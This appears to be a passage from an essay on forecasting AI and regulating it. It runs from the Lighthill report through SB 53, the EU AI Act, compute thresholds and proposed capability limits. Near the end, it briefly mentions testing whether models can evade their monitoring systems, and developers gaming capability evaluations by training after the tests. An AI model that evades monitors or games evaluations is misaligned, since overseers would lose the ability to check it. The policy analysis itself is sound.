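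Lighthill was less accurate about particulars. In the 1990s banks began using neural networks to read the handwritten amounts on cheques, and people could dictate to a home computer. Both kinds of program learned from examples. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would restrict such learning to a tiny vocabulary, like the ten digits, but a program that learns to tell words apart doesn't have to search through every combination. Oddly, he was fairly friendly to research on neural networks, provided it stayed close to the study of the brain.

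The BBC filmed a debate about Lighthill's report at the Royal Institution in June 1973. The programme's description, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, called him very pessimistic that computers, "even the very largest", could give robots anything like human intelligence. His opponents were Richard Gregory; Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh; and John McCarthy, the American who had named AI. McCarthy's notes, SAILDART's *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), define AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from both their uses and their form in people or animals. Lighthill's scheme did not include that aim, so he had judged AI only by its usefulness to neighbouring fields.

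McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but conceded that researchers often showed off a program that did something new without explaining how it worked, and that some had published predictions that failed. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that a program would beat the chess master David Levy by 1978, and he lost.

According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after Lighthill's report. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Lighthill's share of the responsibility is less clear. Agar found that the council had steered him before he started, and the Edinburgh researchers were already quarrelling over paperwork and computer time.

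Britain then overcorrected. The government and industry, alarmed by a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers, launched the Alvey programme in 1983 with about £350 million for AI, chips and software. Much of its AI work went into systems built from rules that programmers collected from experts and wrote by hand. Some of these systems were useful, but they were not a route to general intelligence.

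Lighthill's forecast was good, but it was a poor reason to cut basic research. He considered anything beyond 2000 too uncertain to influence "any present research decisions whatever". That cutoff makes sense for a factory robot that has to pay for itself. But basic research often takes more than 28 years to produce useful results, and a council that ignores later results will fund too little of it.

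Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the Edinburgh researchers, had built a typewriter with a crude form of predictive text, and he sided with Lighthill. His doctoral student Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks. Hinton later had difficulty finding funding in Britain and went to the United States. Nobody in 1972 could have foreseen language models from that typewriter, which is a reason for funding bodies to keep a few unpromising projects going.

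### Joy's proposal to give up some research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that his unease began when he met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He came to think that by about 2030 computers might be powerful enough for the machines Kurzweil described. He worried that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might all produce things that copy themselves, so that one careless or malicious person could do the kind of damage that used to require a state.

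His remedy was "relinquishment". According to a press report that IATP reproduces, he proposed limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. That precedent is awkward because the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

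Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and called instead for ethical guidelines and oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. He did accept narrower limits, which Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* discusses. For example, engineers could agree not to build tiny machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

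Joy and Kurzweil expected much the same machines but recommended opposite policies, because they disagreed about whether a ban would hold and what it would sacrifice. The claim that the technology was inevitable was too strong. As far as anyone knows, no one has cloned a human being, although scientists have long known roughly how they might try. No government tried Joy's ban, and 26 years later nobody has built the self-copying nanomachines he feared. But the ban would have sacrificed substantial benefits. A broad halt to AI research in 2000 would have prevented AlphaFold 2 as well as the risks of today's models.

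### The evidence dilemma

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, used the name "evidence dilemma" for the problem lawmakers face when AI advances faster than the evidence about it. Rules made early, on limited evidence, may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in what AI can do, and it may then be too late to reduce the harm. The 2026 edition kept the idea and added that evidence about risks still emerges slowly while capabilities improve quickly.

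Suppose, as a simplified example, that a rule would cost companies $1 billion and, if AI acquired some dangerous ability in the next five years, would prevent $50 billion of damage. The rule is worth having if the chance of AI acquiring the ability is above 2 per cent. A forecaster who puts that chance at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent should both support the rule, but one who puts it at 1 per cent should not. If the rule has only a one in five chance of working, the break-even point rises to 10 per cent. But small probabilities are hard to get right. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and it won one.

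Waiting is better if good evidence will arrive before the harm and a rule can follow quickly, but rules are usually slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models; lawmakers added those rules after ChatGPT became popular. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI in products such as machinery, to August 2028. The earlier date is 80 months after the proposal. At METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than two-thousandfold in that time.

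The 2025 report also described ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can set up early warning systems, tie specific precautions to specific evidence of risk, or make developers show that a model is safe before releasing it. All of these commit a government in advance to act, without requiring it to name a date.

### California's veto and the laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut their models down, and pay for outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as agreeing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he refused to settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

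According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom's main objections were that the bill ignored whether a system was used where mistakes were dangerous, and that it put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked evidence. He responded in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill, and added that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

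Asking where capabilities are heading is better than asking only what present models can do, but it could not have removed the uncertainty, since forecasts from the same data vary widely. Newsom appointed a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and the group reported in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

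All these laws need a way to pick out the most powerful models, and they use training compute:

| Law | Models it singles out | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Training cost over $100 million |
| SB 53, California | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Most duties only for developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| RAISE Act, New York | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
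| AI Act, EU | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The Commission can add models that used less |

The American threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Outsiders estimated at the time that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The order covered models trained with about five times that many or more, and no one was known to have trained one yet. The EU set its threshold just low enough to include GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the state laws still use its threshold.

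Lawmakers had good reasons to count the operations used in training. A company can estimate the number before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The number is also hard to dispute, and a threshold based on it spares universities and small firms, which could not afford to reach it. For several years, models trained with more compute were usually more capable.

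### What happens to a fixed line

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took considerably less. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed to another Anthropic co-founder's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 counts those stages too, so the comparison with its threshold is fair.

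Under California's law, a model below the line is not a "frontier model", so Anthropic does not have to publish the report required with each new frontier model, even if its model is among the best in the world. The company very likely remains covered, because any large developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the line must have a safety framework. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more compute.

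The practical loss is small in this case, since Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. But if a rival reached the same capabilities without crossing 10<sup>26</sup> operations, SB 53 would not require it to give California a framework, model report or incident report. New York's threshold has the same gap.

The EU's lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> probably covers more of these models, though "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup> could be above or below it. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its provider must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk because of what it can do or how many people use it, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

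Better training methods explain why a fixed number goes out of date. Researchers have measured yearly efficiency gains of about threefold and sixfold. At those rates, the operations needed to match a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> in 2023 would fall like this:

| Year | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
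| 2025 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

By 2026, a developer could build a model as capable as those that worried lawmakers in 2023 and stay below even the EU's threshold. To keep covering the same capabilities, the threshold would have to fall every year. It would soon cover hundreds of harmless models and the small firms that lawmakers meant to spare. Whether lowering it is worthwhile depends on whether lawmakers want the rule to cover models above a certain level of danger or only the few best models of the day.

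Newsom's warning about smaller models looks more justified after Kaplan's disclosure, although Newsom meant specialised models and the Claude models are general. He then signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold but requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions. One option is to replace the operations threshold with one based on how much a company spends on developing AI. Companies would find it harder to avoid a spending threshold by training more efficiently, but it would miss a cheap model from a small company.

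The disclosure matters more for proposed treaties, which would limit AI by monitoring the world's large computing centres. If frontier models need less computing, a secret project can use a smaller centre. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most such treaty plans. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that only monitored centres could make dangerous use of them. Another participant replied that the damage to these plans depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need, and guessed that even with the newest methods a model like Fable 5.0 would take about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Inspectors could still notice a project of that size, though they would have less time before more efficient methods made it too small to detect.

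### A limit on measured capability

A model can be measured by its performance instead of the resources used to train it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using a measure from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's pretraining loss figures.

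Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next piece of text, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Models don't soon reach a perfect score on this measure, as they can on an exam, and researchers can forecast a model's loss before a big training run.

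Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to using loss as the basis. It ignores the second stage of training, which is called reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's version of a general capability index beside them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
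|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Loss indicates only the minimum a model can do, so a model with a higher loss may still be more capable. Kaplan also expects such a limit to be easy to game. Companies could put smaller base models through heavier reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that companies could also use a pause to find better ways to train.

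Kaplan would combine a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. This would cover o3, but only after OpenAI had trained it. Companies can also game a capability score, for example by waiting until after the tests to train a model on the skills being measured.

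The two companies disagree less than the headlines about a "speed limit" suggest, since Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Both would have to obey whatever measure they agreed on, so neither is a neutral judge of it. Any number they agree on will also have the same weakness as 10<sup>26</sup>. The people who set it will base it on the models they know, and competitors will look for a way to make better models without reaching it.

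### What each error costs

For workers, overestimating AI can be as damaging as underestimating it. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Hinton advised, they would have been badly short of them by the early 2020s. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far and that quality had suffered, and it began hiring people again. The harm from underestimating AI takes longer to appear. A government that judges AI by today's programs may pay to retrain clerks for office jobs that disappear soon after they qualify.

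Schools have to plan more than a decade ahead. A child who starts at five in 2026 will leave at eighteen in 2039, a year before Erdil's median date for full automation. Lessons in how to phrase a request to a 2026 chatbot will be useless by then. But a school that stops teaching children to write, because it expects machines to do it, is staking their only schooling on a forecast. If AI falls short of that forecast, the children will be unable to write, and even if it doesn't, they may be unable to tell whether what AI writes is any good.

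An investor can be right about AI and still lose money by being early. Suppose a company borrows at 10 per cent a year to build a data centre and expects customers in two years, but they take six to arrive. The debt is then 46 per cent larger than planned (1.1<sup>4</sup> = 1.46), and the chips are four years older. An investor who waits for proof avoids this risk but pays a much higher price for shares, and a country that waits may have to rent its computing from others. In 1973, Michie was already asking Britain to buy American computers.

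Acting too late on safety can do more harm than acting too early, because a legislature can repeal a useless rule but cannot undo a catastrophe. This is a reason to act early, but it doesn't justify every precaution. Rules are easier to pass than to repeal, and they can favor large companies, which can afford lawyers that small competitors can't. False alarms also make people trust later warnings less. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce lies. It released the model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but for years people cited GPT-2 to mock later warnings.

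Some critics think that talk of future machines is harmful because it draws attention away from the harms AI does now. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper responded that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored badly paid data workers, the use of people's work without permission, and the concentration of power in a few companies. On this view, AI companies benefit when worry about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet distracts people from asking why an existing program turned down a loan.

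Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who read about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Most people remained more concerned about the immediate harms. The experiments are good evidence about newspaper readers, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time in each session, and foundations, which have to choose which researchers to fund.

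The EU postponed its rules on hiring, exams and credit because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready, and businesses had lobbied for simpler rules. Distraction by fear of superintelligence was not the reason, even though the delayed rules concern programs that people already use and the duties for the most powerful models had applied since August 2025. Some measures serve both groups of critics. Employees with legal protection can report a biased program as well as a dangerous one, if the law is broad enough. SB 53 mostly protects those who report catastrophic risks, so California would have to widen it to cover reports of bias.
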